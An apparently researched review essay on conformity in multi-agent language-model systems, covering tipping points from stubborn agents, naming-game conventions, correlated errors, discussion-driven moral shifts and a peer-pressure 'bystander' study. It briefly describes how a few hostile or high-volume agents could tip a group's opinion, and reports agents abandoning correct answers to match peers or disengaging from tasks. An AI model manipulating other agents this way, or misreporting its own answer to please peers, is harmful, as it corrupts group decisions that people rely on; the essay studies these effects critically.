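A group that starts evenly split usually settles on the side its agents lean toward, unless something pushes it the other way. De Marzo and colleagues pushed groups by adding agents whose opinion never changed. They added 35 agents fixed on "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary Gemma 3 27B agents that supported gender self-identification. The ordinary agents switched, and they did not switch back after the fixed agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group went back to renewable energy once the fixed agents left, even when there were 225 of them.

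The formula also gives the tipping point, the number of fixed agents at which the group switches abruptly. Let z be the ratio of fixed agents to ordinary ones. An ordinary agent's list now includes both kinds, so if the fixed agents all hold B, the collective opinion on the list is (m − z)/(1 + z). Substituting this for m inside the tanh and again finding where two crossings meet gives the critical z.

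In the worked example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the group tips when there are about 0.40 fixed agents per ordinary agent, so 20 agents fixed on B are enough to tip 50 ordinary agents that had nearly all held A. When the 20 leave, the ordinary agents' average is about −0.90, and it settles at −0.87, so they stay on B. By the same calculation, only three agents fixed on A would be needed to bring them back, because the group leans toward A and h = 0.2 is already close to the limit above which it could not stay on B.

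This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. To measure it, De Marzo and colleagues started with 30 agents fixed on B beside 50 ordinary ones. They reduced the number of fixed agents step by step to zero, added agents fixed on A until there were 30, and then reversed the process. With the gender pair, the group switched opinion at different points in each direction. Between those points, the group could hold either opinion with the same number of fixed agents, depending on which opinion the earlier fixed agents had favored. Across models and pairs, the observed switching points clustered around the predicted ones.

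Delay may explain part of the gap between the two paths. The group had 50 steps to adjust after each change. If a step is one agent's update, as it is elsewhere in the paper, each ordinary agent answered only about once before the next change. The test with 35 agents is better evidence that the group locks, because the group stayed where it was after the fixed agents left.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that a small number of hostile agents could exploit this, and that for some pairs a number below 10% of the ordinary agents is enough. But in their main demonstration, the fixed agents made up 41% of everybody present. Their formula gives a tipping point below 10% only when the majority force (β) is weak and the group has almost no leaning (h). With h = 0, the tipping point is about 10% at β = 1.5, 19% at β = 2 and 32% at β = 3, and any leaning toward the group's current opinion raises it.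 A strong majority force also makes a group harder to free once it has been tipped.

An attacker might not need that many agents, though. Each agent responds to the collective opinion it sees, so a few agents that post very often can look like a large group if the others count messages instead of members.

### Arbitrary choices and the size of the group

The method comes from an earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on choices where neither option was better. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

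The two options were the letters k and z, which the software swapped at random to cancel out a slight preference for one letter. Without that preference, the formula reduces to P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1], which fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Whether a group can agree completely depends on its size. When all agents hold the same opinion, the next one to update will break away with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents produces about N·e^(−2β) dissenters per round. If this number is well above one, at least one agent nearly always disagrees. It falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia reached the same threshold by calculating how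 far the collective opinion fluctuates.

In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which complete agreement became very unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The time GPT-4 Turbo needed with 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

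AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, describes this limit as the size at which a group starts to split into two factions. That may overstate the disagreement, because in the simulations a group counted as split if even one agent still disagreed at the deadline. A very large group with β = 2 would be far beyond its limit, but about 98% of its members would agree at any moment, which is enough for many purposes.

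The press release also compares the limits with the 150 to 200 people who can supposedly maintain a group without strict rules. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* is rightly more careful, since people coordinate through relationships, language and shared goals, whereas these agents only read a list. Its more practical example of the risk is that coding agents might keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase.

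The later study, by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, found a different effect of group size. For the three models tested in groups of 20 to 500, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, and the leaning became weaker. This would make larger groups somewhat easier to lock. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two studies used different models and labels, and the earlier prompt called the other agents "friends". Applying the limits from 2024 to newer models requires measuring β again.

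### What "misaligned" means here

AI researchers usually call a system misaligned when it acts against human values or its developer's intentions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues use "collective misalignment" more narrowly, for a group that settles against the option it leans toward when it starts evenly split. Neither "mandatory voting" nor "voluntary voting" was designated the right answer, so a group that leans toward the first but locks on the second has not done anything unsafe.

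Dolan nevertheless reports that the groups took positions opposed to their safety training or individual preferences. The experiments support the claim about preferences, but they did not test whether agents would do anything their training forbids. According to City St George's, University of London, another team explicitly uses the same term to mean a mismatch between what the agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values.

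De Marzo and colleagues estimated h, the term for individual preferences, from answers that agents gave while looking at a list of peers. Agents might answer the same question differently without the list, so h may not reflect the preferences they have alone. The study therefore shows that a group's outcome depends on where it starts, but not whether agents that give acceptable answers alone would give unacceptable ones together. Finding that out would require testing the same agents alone on questions that have an acceptable answer.

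The agents also did little or no reasoning, because De Marzo and colleagues switched it off in the Qwen3 and Gemini models and set it to minimal in GPT-5 mini. In the tests by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning cut conformity by half, so it might lower β enough to free some of these groups. Reasoning might also strengthen the leaning, since an agent that thinks about fossil fuels can find reasons for its view.

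An agent that remembers why it held its first opinion could be harder to push into the wrong state, but also harder to get out of it. De Marzo told Dolan that the set-up was deliberately minimal and that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. That is plausible for choosing between two letters. When a choice has consequences, however, the agents also learn from the results. A group that locks on a bad design will see tests fail, but these experiments gave the agents no such feedback.

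The dependence on the starting point should carry over best to working systems, because it needs only a steep response curve and a leaning that isn't too strong. A builder who always starts a group from scratch could miss it, since the same group may behave quite differently when it joins a thread where most messages already support the wrong side.

### Agreement without influence

A group can also agree without its members influencing one another. If every agent leans strongly toward A, they will all choose A, and the result looks the same as conformity. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) tried to distinguish such shared leanings from conformity.

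De Nobili placed copies of one model on a square grid, where each agent saw only its four nearest neighbours. Each agent had the state "yes" or "no". He gave each agent its neighbours' states and asked which state it would like to have. He used the replies to estimate how much an agent's own bias and each neighbour contributed to its choice. He ran the experiment with three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, at many temperatures.

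The bias dominated in all three. Phi-4-mini hardly reacted to its neighbours. Llama 3.1 8B reacted the most, but even at the lowest temperature its bias was about 2.8, roughly eight times the effect of each neighbour (about 0.35). De Nobili concludes that agreement among such agents is one agent's opinion repeated many times.

The ratio of 8 to 1 compares the bias with a single neighbour, so it understates the neighbours' combined influence. Four neighbours who agree have a combined effect of 1.4, half that of the bias. According to De Nobili's formula, an agent with four neighbours against it would still choose its preferred answer about 94% of the time. In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, β is 1.4 and h is 2, but a group with that β can lock only if h is below about 0.11. De Nobili's result therefore does not contradict theirs, because his Llama agents leaned far too strongly towards their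 preferred answer to get stuck on the other one.

Much of that leaning was probably a preference for the word "yes". When De Nobili swapped the two labels, the groups of Llama and Phi agents ended up in roughly the mirror image of their earlier state, so they had been following the word itself. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had seen the same preference in 2024 and used meaningless letters to avoid it. De Nobili also found in preliminary tests that changing the prompt could greatly change the balance between bias and influence. His results come from these models under one very bare prompt, so they don't show that small models generally ignore their peers.

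De Nobili's experiment is still a useful warning that agreement among agents doesn't always mean they influenced one another. By one statistical measure, the Phi-4-mini groups resembled a standard model of a magnet whose atoms interact, although the agents barely responded to one another. He treats the resemblance as a coincidence.

But he overstates the case when he writes that agreement is strong evidence only if it comes from agents influencing each other. Influence can also make agreement worthless as evidence, as it did for the five code reviewers. A strong shared bias and a strong majority force both remove the independence that makes agreement informative.

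### Do more capable models follow the majority more?

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve. In the 2024 study, models that scored higher on a broad knowledge exam generally stayed coordinated in larger groups. In the later study, the larger model in each of three families tended to have the higher β, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

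In tests with right answers, though, larger models often conform less. Soffer and colleagues found this, and Bellina and colleagues found that larger models resisted conforming better on easy images but remained vulnerable on those at the limit of their ability.

The two patterns are compatible because the tasks give an agent different information. When it has to choose between k and z, the prompt contains only the list of peers, and following the majority is a sensible way to use it. A weaker model responds to the list more erratically, so its β is lower. Poor counting does not seem to be the cause, since De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found no major differences between the models in simple counting tasks. On a question with a right answer, a capable model also has its own solution, which acts like a strong leaning toward the correct option.

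Two invented models illustrate this. On questions with a right answer, the smaller model has β = 2 and leans toward that answer with h = 0.5, while the larger has β = 3 and h = 1.2. On an arbitrary choice, where h is zero for both, the smaller model sides with a 75% majority 88% of the time and the larger one does so 95% of the time. When all their peers agree on a wrong answer, the smaller model gives the right one only 12% of the time and the larger one 77%. The larger model therefore follows the majority more often on the arbitrary choice but less often when the majority is wrong. Nobody has yet shown that the formula fits questions with right answers, so this is only a possible explanation.

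Other results are consistent with this. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that four unanimous peers overturned an average of 22.8% of 23 models' correct answers on a knowledge exam, so the models usually kept their correct answers even when the whole group disagreed. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but mainly toward answers close to their own. They hardly moved toward distant answers, which their own leaning would oppose most strongly.

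Greater capability does not automatically give this protection on opinions. The larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models had slightly stronger leanings than the smaller ones. The larger Qwen2.5 model had much weaker leanings and a higher β, both of which make its groups easier to lock. GPT-5 mini also had a fairly high β, but only about 30% of its pairs could lock, compared with over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, a difference that could not have been predicted from β alone.

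*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found that conformity did not rise or fall consistently with capability in its simulated social situations. Conformity was 64% for GPT-4o-mini (the weakest model in the set), 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (one of the strongest) and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper suggests that training method matters more than model size, but it didn't test this directly. Its prompt also encouraged dissenting agents to fit in, so the rates may partly reflect how well each model follows instructions.

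Until researchers measure β and h in the same models on both arbitrary choices and questions with right answers, capability is a poor guide to whether a group will lock. A builder would learn more by measuring the response curve of the model and prompt they plan to use.

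## How group size and shared training change the outcome

The agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied could see everyone's opinion. In many systems an agent knows only the few others it has dealt with, but the group can still settle on a single choice. Researchers study this with the naming game, a simple model of how people come to share words and greetings without anyone deciding on them.

### The naming game

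The software picks two agents at random and shows both the same list of words, shuffled separately for each. Each agent chooses a word without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what the other chose, and the software picks a new pair.

Each agent's memory holds only its own last five rounds: the word it chose, its partner's word, whether they matched, and the points it received. It is prompted to maximise its own score, with no mention of a wider population, so no agent has the goal of agreement across the population.

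In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with groups of 24 agents and a list of ten letters. The agents in each group were all copies of the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. With every model, the group eventually settled on one letter. But groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when the model had shown no preference among them on its first move.

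To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time, no different from chance. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch, regardless of which letter it had chosen.

Agents began to favor M at the third choice. An agent that had first played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The chance of choosing M, averaged over the eight most likely histories, was 56.3%. Agents therefore encountered M and matched on it more often, which made them even more likely to choose it. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would have shown no preference.

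One critique dismissed as trivial the finding that a model repeats its earlier choice in later rounds. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the bias toward one letter. That is a good answer, because repetition can explain why a group agrees, but each letter would win about half the time if the agents treated both alike.

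The stronger letter was also harder to replace. Flint Ashery and colleagues let groups agree on one letter and then added agents that always chose the other. With Llama 3 70B, the smallest share of added agents that could overturn a convention was 2%, or one agent in 48. With Llama 2 70B, it was as high as 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents that had agreed on Q drifted back to M even when no such agents were added.

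### From two agents to a million

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to study what happens as a group grows. It tested Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B on eleven pairs of words with a social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Again, all the agents in a group ran on the same model.

Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them. With two words to choose from and five remembered rounds, an agent's memory can take only 1,365 forms. The researchers obtained each model's word probabilities for every form, stored them, and had the simulated agents draw from them. Where the researchers could also run live models, the results agreed closely with the simulations. The largest simulated groups had a million agents, according to Quadir, who wrote the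 university's press release.

In groups of 24, interaction changed the outcome in three ways. The table gives an example of each, and all three examples occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o.

| Word pair | First choice of an agent with no memory | Outcome in groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| American / Mexican | Leans toward "Mexican" | The leaning becomes stronger |
| White / African | Neutral | Favours "African" |
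| straight / gay | Leans toward "straight" | Favours "gay" |

The classic naming game predicts only the first of these effects, because its agents' preferences, if they have any, don't change with experience. A language model's preference can change with its memory, as it did with Q and M, so after a few mismatches the model may favour a word it would not have picked at the start.

The effects also varied by model. Agents on all four models started with nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his". At 24 agents, GPT-4o groups showed only mild effects, while Llama groups almost always settled on the same word of each pair.

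### Why large groups become predictable

As the groups grew, one word of each pair won more often. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. Above a critical size, which varied from case to case, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word.

This happens because chance matters less in a large group. Suppose every agent picks its first word by tossing a coin. The share choosing either word will typically differ from half by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a percentage point in a group of 10,000. In a small group, a lucky early lead can fill most agents' memories with one word before the models' own tendencies have much effect. In a large group, no word gets a big lead by luck, so the models' tendencies determine the outcome.

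Flint and colleagues worked out what happens when a group is so large that chance disappears altogether. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. It changes as follows:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents leaving state k when they play a round, and the second counts agents entering it. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i x_j and ends up in state k with probability P_k(i, j). The equation contains no randomness and every group starts with all memories empty, so a very large group follows the same path every time.

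In most cases, that path leads to full agreement on the stronger word. For some models and pairs, agreement on the weaker word is unstable, and a small disturbance ends it. For others, agreement on either word is stable, so a group that began with everyone using the weaker word could keep using it, similar to the metastable states that De Marzo and colleagues found. Even then, a large group with empty memories ends up on the stronger word because it starts on that side of the boundary between the two outcomes.

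The critical size depends on how strongly the model's responses favour one word. Llama's responses to "short" and "tall" were so one-sided that even two agents always settled on the same word. With QwQ and the pair "Black" and "White", luck still affected the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000. The coin-tossing example roughly explains why the range is so wide. A tendency of one percentage point is easily lost among random swings of 10 points but usually outweighs swings of half a point. Because the swings shrink with the square root of the group's size, a tendency ten times weaker needs a group about a hundred times larger.

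Group size can also change which word a group settles on. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight", and only groups of six or more shifted to "gay", so a trial with four agents would have missed the reversal.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had found the opposite effect of size on agreement, with larger groups often failing to agree completely. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents see, because their own agents know only their recent partners. The studies also define agreement differently. In the naming game, a group has agreed once 98% of its recent rounds are matches, whereas De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia counted a group as split if one agent still disagreed. Even in the naming game, large Llama groups remained mixed on "old" and "young" and on "less" and "more".

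Flint and colleagues limit their claim. Their "misalignment" is again a mismatch with the agents' own preferences, and they do not say which outcome would be desirable. Any agent could meet any other, and all were copies. The probabilities are also specific to this game, so the same model might lean differently in a realistic task. The main results held when the researchers changed the rewards, the memory length and the models' randomness. When agents also exchanged short reasons for their choices, groups still developed preferences that grew stronger with size, but the researchers have not yet tested some effects, including reversal, in that version.

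The game rewards agents only for matching each other, whereas an agent reviewing code gets no reward for agreeing with the other reviewers and can look at evidence besides their votes. The critical sizes therefore don't show how many reviewers a builder can safely use, though the dependence on size is a reason to test groups of different sizes.

### Ten votes that are worth two

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without any contact. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to fail on the same questions, so ten of their votes contain less information than ten independent votes.

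The correlation between two agents' errors, written ρ, measures how strongly their mistakes are linked. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of votes from this correlation. If n agents are each right with probability p, and every pair has the same ρ, the share of right votes varies from question to question with a variance of

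p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With k independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten agents with a ρ of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent votes. Adding more agents hardly helps, because a hundred would count as only 1.98 votes, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

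The effective number does not determine how much a group gains from voting, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out, even though it is often read as the number of voters in a majority vote. Two invented groups of ten agents show how much that gain can differ. In both, each agent is right 80% of the time, ρ is 0.5, and a coin toss settles ties.

In the first group, all the agents copy one answer on a random half of the questions and work independently on the rest. The majority is right 89% of the time. In the second group, every agent answers two thirds of the questions correctly, but the remaining third contain a trap that each agent avoids 40% of the time. The majority is right only 76% of the time, which is worse than a single agent. This is because each agent usually falls into the trap, and voting makes the wrong answer even more likely. The approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect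 in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which is based on the effective number, would give about 84% for both groups. A builder needs to know how the errors are spread over the questions as well as their average correlation.

The correlation must also be calculated from the models' errors, not their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models gave the equivalent of only 1.6 independent evaluations, but it calculated this from how often the models voted yes. Five perfect models would vote the same way on every package, and the same calculation would count them as a single evaluation.

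### Telling shared error from influence

Agents can reach a false consensus because they began with the same error or because an error spread among them. An experimenter can distinguish the two by recording each agent's answer before and after it reads the others' messages. The table shows three invented cases in which all ten agents end up wrong.

| Wrong before contact | Wrong after contact | Explanation | Result of a vote before contact |
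|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Shared error | Wrong, with no dissent |
| 3 | 10 | Influence | Right, by 7 to 3 |
| 6 | 10 | Some of each | Wrong, but with four dissenters |

In all three cases the final vote is 10 to 0, so the vote alone doesn't show the cause. Keeping the agents apart until they have voted would help only if the cause is their influence on one another.

The comparison needs a control because a language model may change its answer just from being asked again. The experimenter can measure how often this happens by asking some agents twice without showing them any messages. Only changes beyond that rate can count as influence. Some of these may still be responses to a good argument, which the experimenter can check by showing the agents only the vote tally.

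The first set of answers is also the right one for calculating ρ, because conformity adds to the correlation once the agents have read one another's messages. A builder who used later answers might replace a good mixture of models when the discussion caused the problem.

### Discussion that shifts moral judgments

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, compared how models rated moral dilemmas alone with how they rated the same dilemmas after a group discussion. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer. The models rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of one model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with the stated goal of reaching a consensus. Each agent then gave a final rating, which it was instructed to treat as private.

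Keshmirian and colleagues found that all six models they tested became more accepting of harm that served a greater good after group discussion. Discussion increased the odds of a higher rating by about 80% overall in dilemmas where somebody directly harms one person, for instance by pushing them, to save several. The increase ranged from less than twofold for GPT-4.1, where it was clear only in groups of three, to about fivefold for Gemma 3. Ratings showed no clear change when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. Groups of people show a similar shift, but the researchers found signs that the models' reasons differ from people's and vary from model to model.

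In one discussion reproduced in the paper, two agents considered a parent who must hand over one of two children to be killed or lose both. The first agent gave handing over one child a rating of 2, and the second gave it a 3. The first then moved to 4, the second to 5, and both finished at 5. They praised each other's points and repeatedly noted that the parent had no free choice.

In this example, the ratings rose as each agent went a little further than the last message. Shared leanings cannot explain the rise, because the copies had the same leanings when they worked alone. Ordinary conformity doesn't explain it either, since no agent started at 5. A study that only checks whether agents join a majority would not detect this pattern.

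The shift may not have required other agents. An agent in a group read and wrote several rounds of argument, while an agent working alone wrote only one. The solo condition therefore does not rule out that a model arguing with itself for six rounds would shift just as far. The request for consensus may also have contributed, though the shift also appeared in the private ratings. The experiment does show that the rating a model gives a dilemma on its own can be a poor guide to its rating after a long discussion.

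### What mixing models can repair

Using different models should make errors less correlated. Suppose copies of one model have a ρ of 0.5 and agents from different models have a ρ of 0.2. Ten copies of one model are then worth 1.8 independent votes. Five copies of each of two models are worth 2.5, because the average correlation falls to one third. Three agents from three different models are worth 2.1, which is more than the ten copies, and they need less than a third as many calls.

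Real models may not be that different from one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models' votes were worth about two independent votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.44. Some of the shared errors may come from sentence pairs on which people also disagree, so the correlation could be lower on questions with a definite answer.

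Other tests with definite answers also found many shared errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 exam problems. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these, but no vote among the 37 could have produced the right answer to the rest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with shared characteristics, and also between more accurate models. Two models from different companies with no announced connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A builder should therefore measure how often candidate models fail together instead of assuming that models from different companies make different errors.

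Mixing can also bring in weaker voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, and when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the vote also counted the weakest model's answer as much as the best one's. The paper adds that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and interprets this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. If the questions had four options, however, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure would be weak evidence of knowledge.

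Agents in a mixed group still influence one another. Five different models may start with independent answers and still follow the first answer posted. In tests by Soffer and colleagues, models gave less weight to majorities labelled as coming from another model family. That could protect a mixed group from a shared mistake, but it could also make members ignore an agent that is right. Flint and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work, and their results give little basis for predicting what a group of Llama and QwQ agents would do when one model tends toward "his" and the other toward "her".

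In one study, groups of language-model agents with more varied values performed better until extreme differences made the group unstable. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) cites this study in its review of research on groups of people and of AI agents.

Mixing models is most useful when they answer separately and measurements show that they fail on different questions. If they all miss the same problem, the group needs outside evidence. In the code-review example, a test that simulates a lost reply would expose the double charge no matter which models reviewed the change.

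## Agents that leave the reasoning to others

A test that simulates a lost reply would expose the double charge, but one of the reviewers has to run it. An agent may reason or contribute less because others are present. Researchers call this loafing, after the term for people who make less effort in groups. A model not trained for teamwork may loaf when its prompt mentions other agents. Training can also teach an agent to contribute nothing if its team gets the reward anyway.

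Loafing is harder to detect than conformity. An agent that copies a correct answer from a peer without checking it produces the same output as one that worked the answer out itself, so researchers have to examine the agent's reasoning, or remove its messages and see what changes.

### A model told that its reviewers agree

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models a puzzle hidden in a system log. To find the correct identifier, a model had to follow a chain of three facts through about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant entries. The prompt opened with a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess.

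Shehata and Li placed the puzzle inside text from three benchmarks: GAIA (questions for general assistants), SWE-bench (reports of software bugs) and Multi-Challenge (long conversations). They used only the text, not the benchmarks' tasks, so the scores don't measure how well the models fix bugs.

In most runs, the prompt also said that a team of auditors, each named as one of the three models, would check the answer and correct any errors. These peers existed only as names in the prompt. A single peer had no stated opinion, but groups of two, three or five had supposedly already agreed on the wrong identifier. Shehata and Li tested each of the three models with 25 line-ups, including one with no peers, on 100 texts from each benchmark, for a total of 22,500 runs. The table gives the share of correct answers.

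| Model and source of the text | No peers | One silent peer | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
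| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The wrong identifier appeared in every run, but without peers the models adopted it at most 2% of the time. Its presence alone therefore can't explain the sharp falls with two peers.

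Claude's accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its score without peers. The puzzle may have been easy for it, although GPT-5.4 also solved every GAIA and SWE-bench puzzle alone, and its accuracy still fell sharply with peers. Shehata and Li regard Multi-Challenge as the better test of Claude because its starting score there was only 0.52. But the detailed scores suggest that Claude fully solved about half of those puzzles and did not attempt the rest, with or without peers. A harder puzzle that Claude does attempt would be a better test.

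The order in which the prompt listed the peers sometimes had a large effect on accuracy. GPT-5.4 got 37% of the GAIA puzzles right when the prompt listed Claude first and GPT second, and 61% when it listed them the other way round. This was the largest difference in 18 such comparisons, and it is unlikely to be chance even after correcting for the number of comparisons. In groups of three, listing Claude first lowered accuracy and listing Gemini or GPT first raised it, so moving one peer from first to second place changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on average.

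The effect of shared model family is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. With five identical peers, Gemini did worst on all three benchmarks when the peers were also Gemini. SWE-bench was the only benchmark where GPT-5.4 did worst with GPT peers (0.29, against 0.47 with Claude peers). On GAIA, it did better with GPT peers (0.62) than with Claude peers (0.43).

### Valid reasoning and a wrong answer

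Shehata and Li also had a model from a different company judge each run's written reasoning, without telling it how many peers the prompt had mentioned. The judge scored how many of the three linked facts the reasoning cited, from 1 for none to 5 for all. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench with two peers, the average was 3.40. Dividing by 5 gives 0.68, which Shehata and Li treat as the validity of the reasoning. Only 0.23 of the final answers were correct, a gap of 0.45. They conclude that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right answer and then deliberately reported the wrong one to please its peers.

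The numbers don't establish that. The 0.68 is an average score, not the share of runs with valid reasoning, and reasoning that cites nothing still scores 0.20. The average also includes runs that ended correctly. If those all scored 5, the wrong runs averaged about 2.9, near the middle of the scale. A model that follows only part of the chain has not found the identifier. Some wrong runs probably did contain a full derivation, but researchers would have to count them to know how many, and the count would not show that the model meant to please anyone.

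A low reasoning score can also mislead. GPT-5.4 answered every GAIA puzzle correctly when working alone, but its reasoning score averaged only 1.07 because it wrote down almost none of its reasoning. Shehata and Li accept the gap as evidence only where a model writes out its reasoning when alone, as GPT-5.4 did on SWE-bench. Where the gap is real, it points to conformity more than loafing, since a model that works out the right answer and then abandons it has still done the reasoning.

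### Adopting the error or dropping the task

The judge also recorded whether each answer adopted, rejected or ignored the wrong identifier. With two peers on SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 74% of runs, which accounts for nearly all of its errors. On Multi-Challenge with one silent peer, GPT-5.4 was wrong in 75% of runs but adopted the identifier in only 7%. So in about two thirds of runs, it neither found the right answer nor adopted the wrong identifier. Shehata and Li call this disengagement from the task.

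The paper also reports disengagement on GAIA, where GPT-5.4 ignored the wrong identifier in 93% of runs with one peer. But it answered correctly in 96% of those runs, so ignoring the identifier did no harm. With two peers, adopting the wrong identifier accounts for about four fifths of its GAIA errors.

When an agent adopts a specific wrong identifier, a checker can compare it with the log, but an agent that disengages from the task may leave no claim to check. Shehata and Li expect a system that passes only low-confidence answers to a person to catch disengagement but miss adoption, because an answer containing an adopted error can look confident.

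### A decay law that the data do not establish

Shehata and Li summarise the effect of peers in a formula:

S = S₀ · e^(−(H/γ)·L)

S is the chance that a model carries its own reasoning through to its final answer, and S₀ is that chance without peers. H is the difficulty of the task, and γ is the model's resistance to pressure. L is the sum of the pressure from each peer, which depends on the peer's position, its authority and whether it belongs to the model's own family.

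Under this formula, each equal increase in pressure reduces S by the same proportion. If one peer reduces S from 1.00 to 0.80, a second equally strong peer reduces it to 0.64, a third to 0.51 and a fourth to 0.41. The paper's "interaction depth limit" is the number of peers at which S first drops below one half, which is four in this example.

Shehata and Li assume the exponential form. They chose it partly because it is simple and never goes below zero, and they state that the data are also consistent with other forms. They haven't estimated values for the peers' contributions, so the formula doesn't yet predict a specific accuracy.

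Some of Shehata and Li's results contradict their formula. It predicts that every extra peer lowers accuracy, but in most cases accuracy was lowest with two peers and partly recovered with more. They point out that the mix of peers changed along with their number, but that can't explain GPT-5.4's results on GAIA. Its accuracy was 0.35 when the prompt listed one Gemini peer and then one GPT peer, and 0.74 when a second GPT peer was added to the end of the list. The formula also predicts a faster decline on harder tasks, but GPT-5.4's accuracy fell most on Multi-Challenge, which Shehata and Li had ranked as the easiest.

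### Separating loafing from conformity

The main objection to the experiment is that the peers are only text in the prompt, and are wrong whenever they give an answer. A model could repeat their answer because it left the checking to them, or because it checked and then deferred, and the design doesn't separate these two explanations. The paper's "loafing rate" is the share of runs in which the model adopted the wrong identifier, which is closer to a measure of conformity than of loafing.

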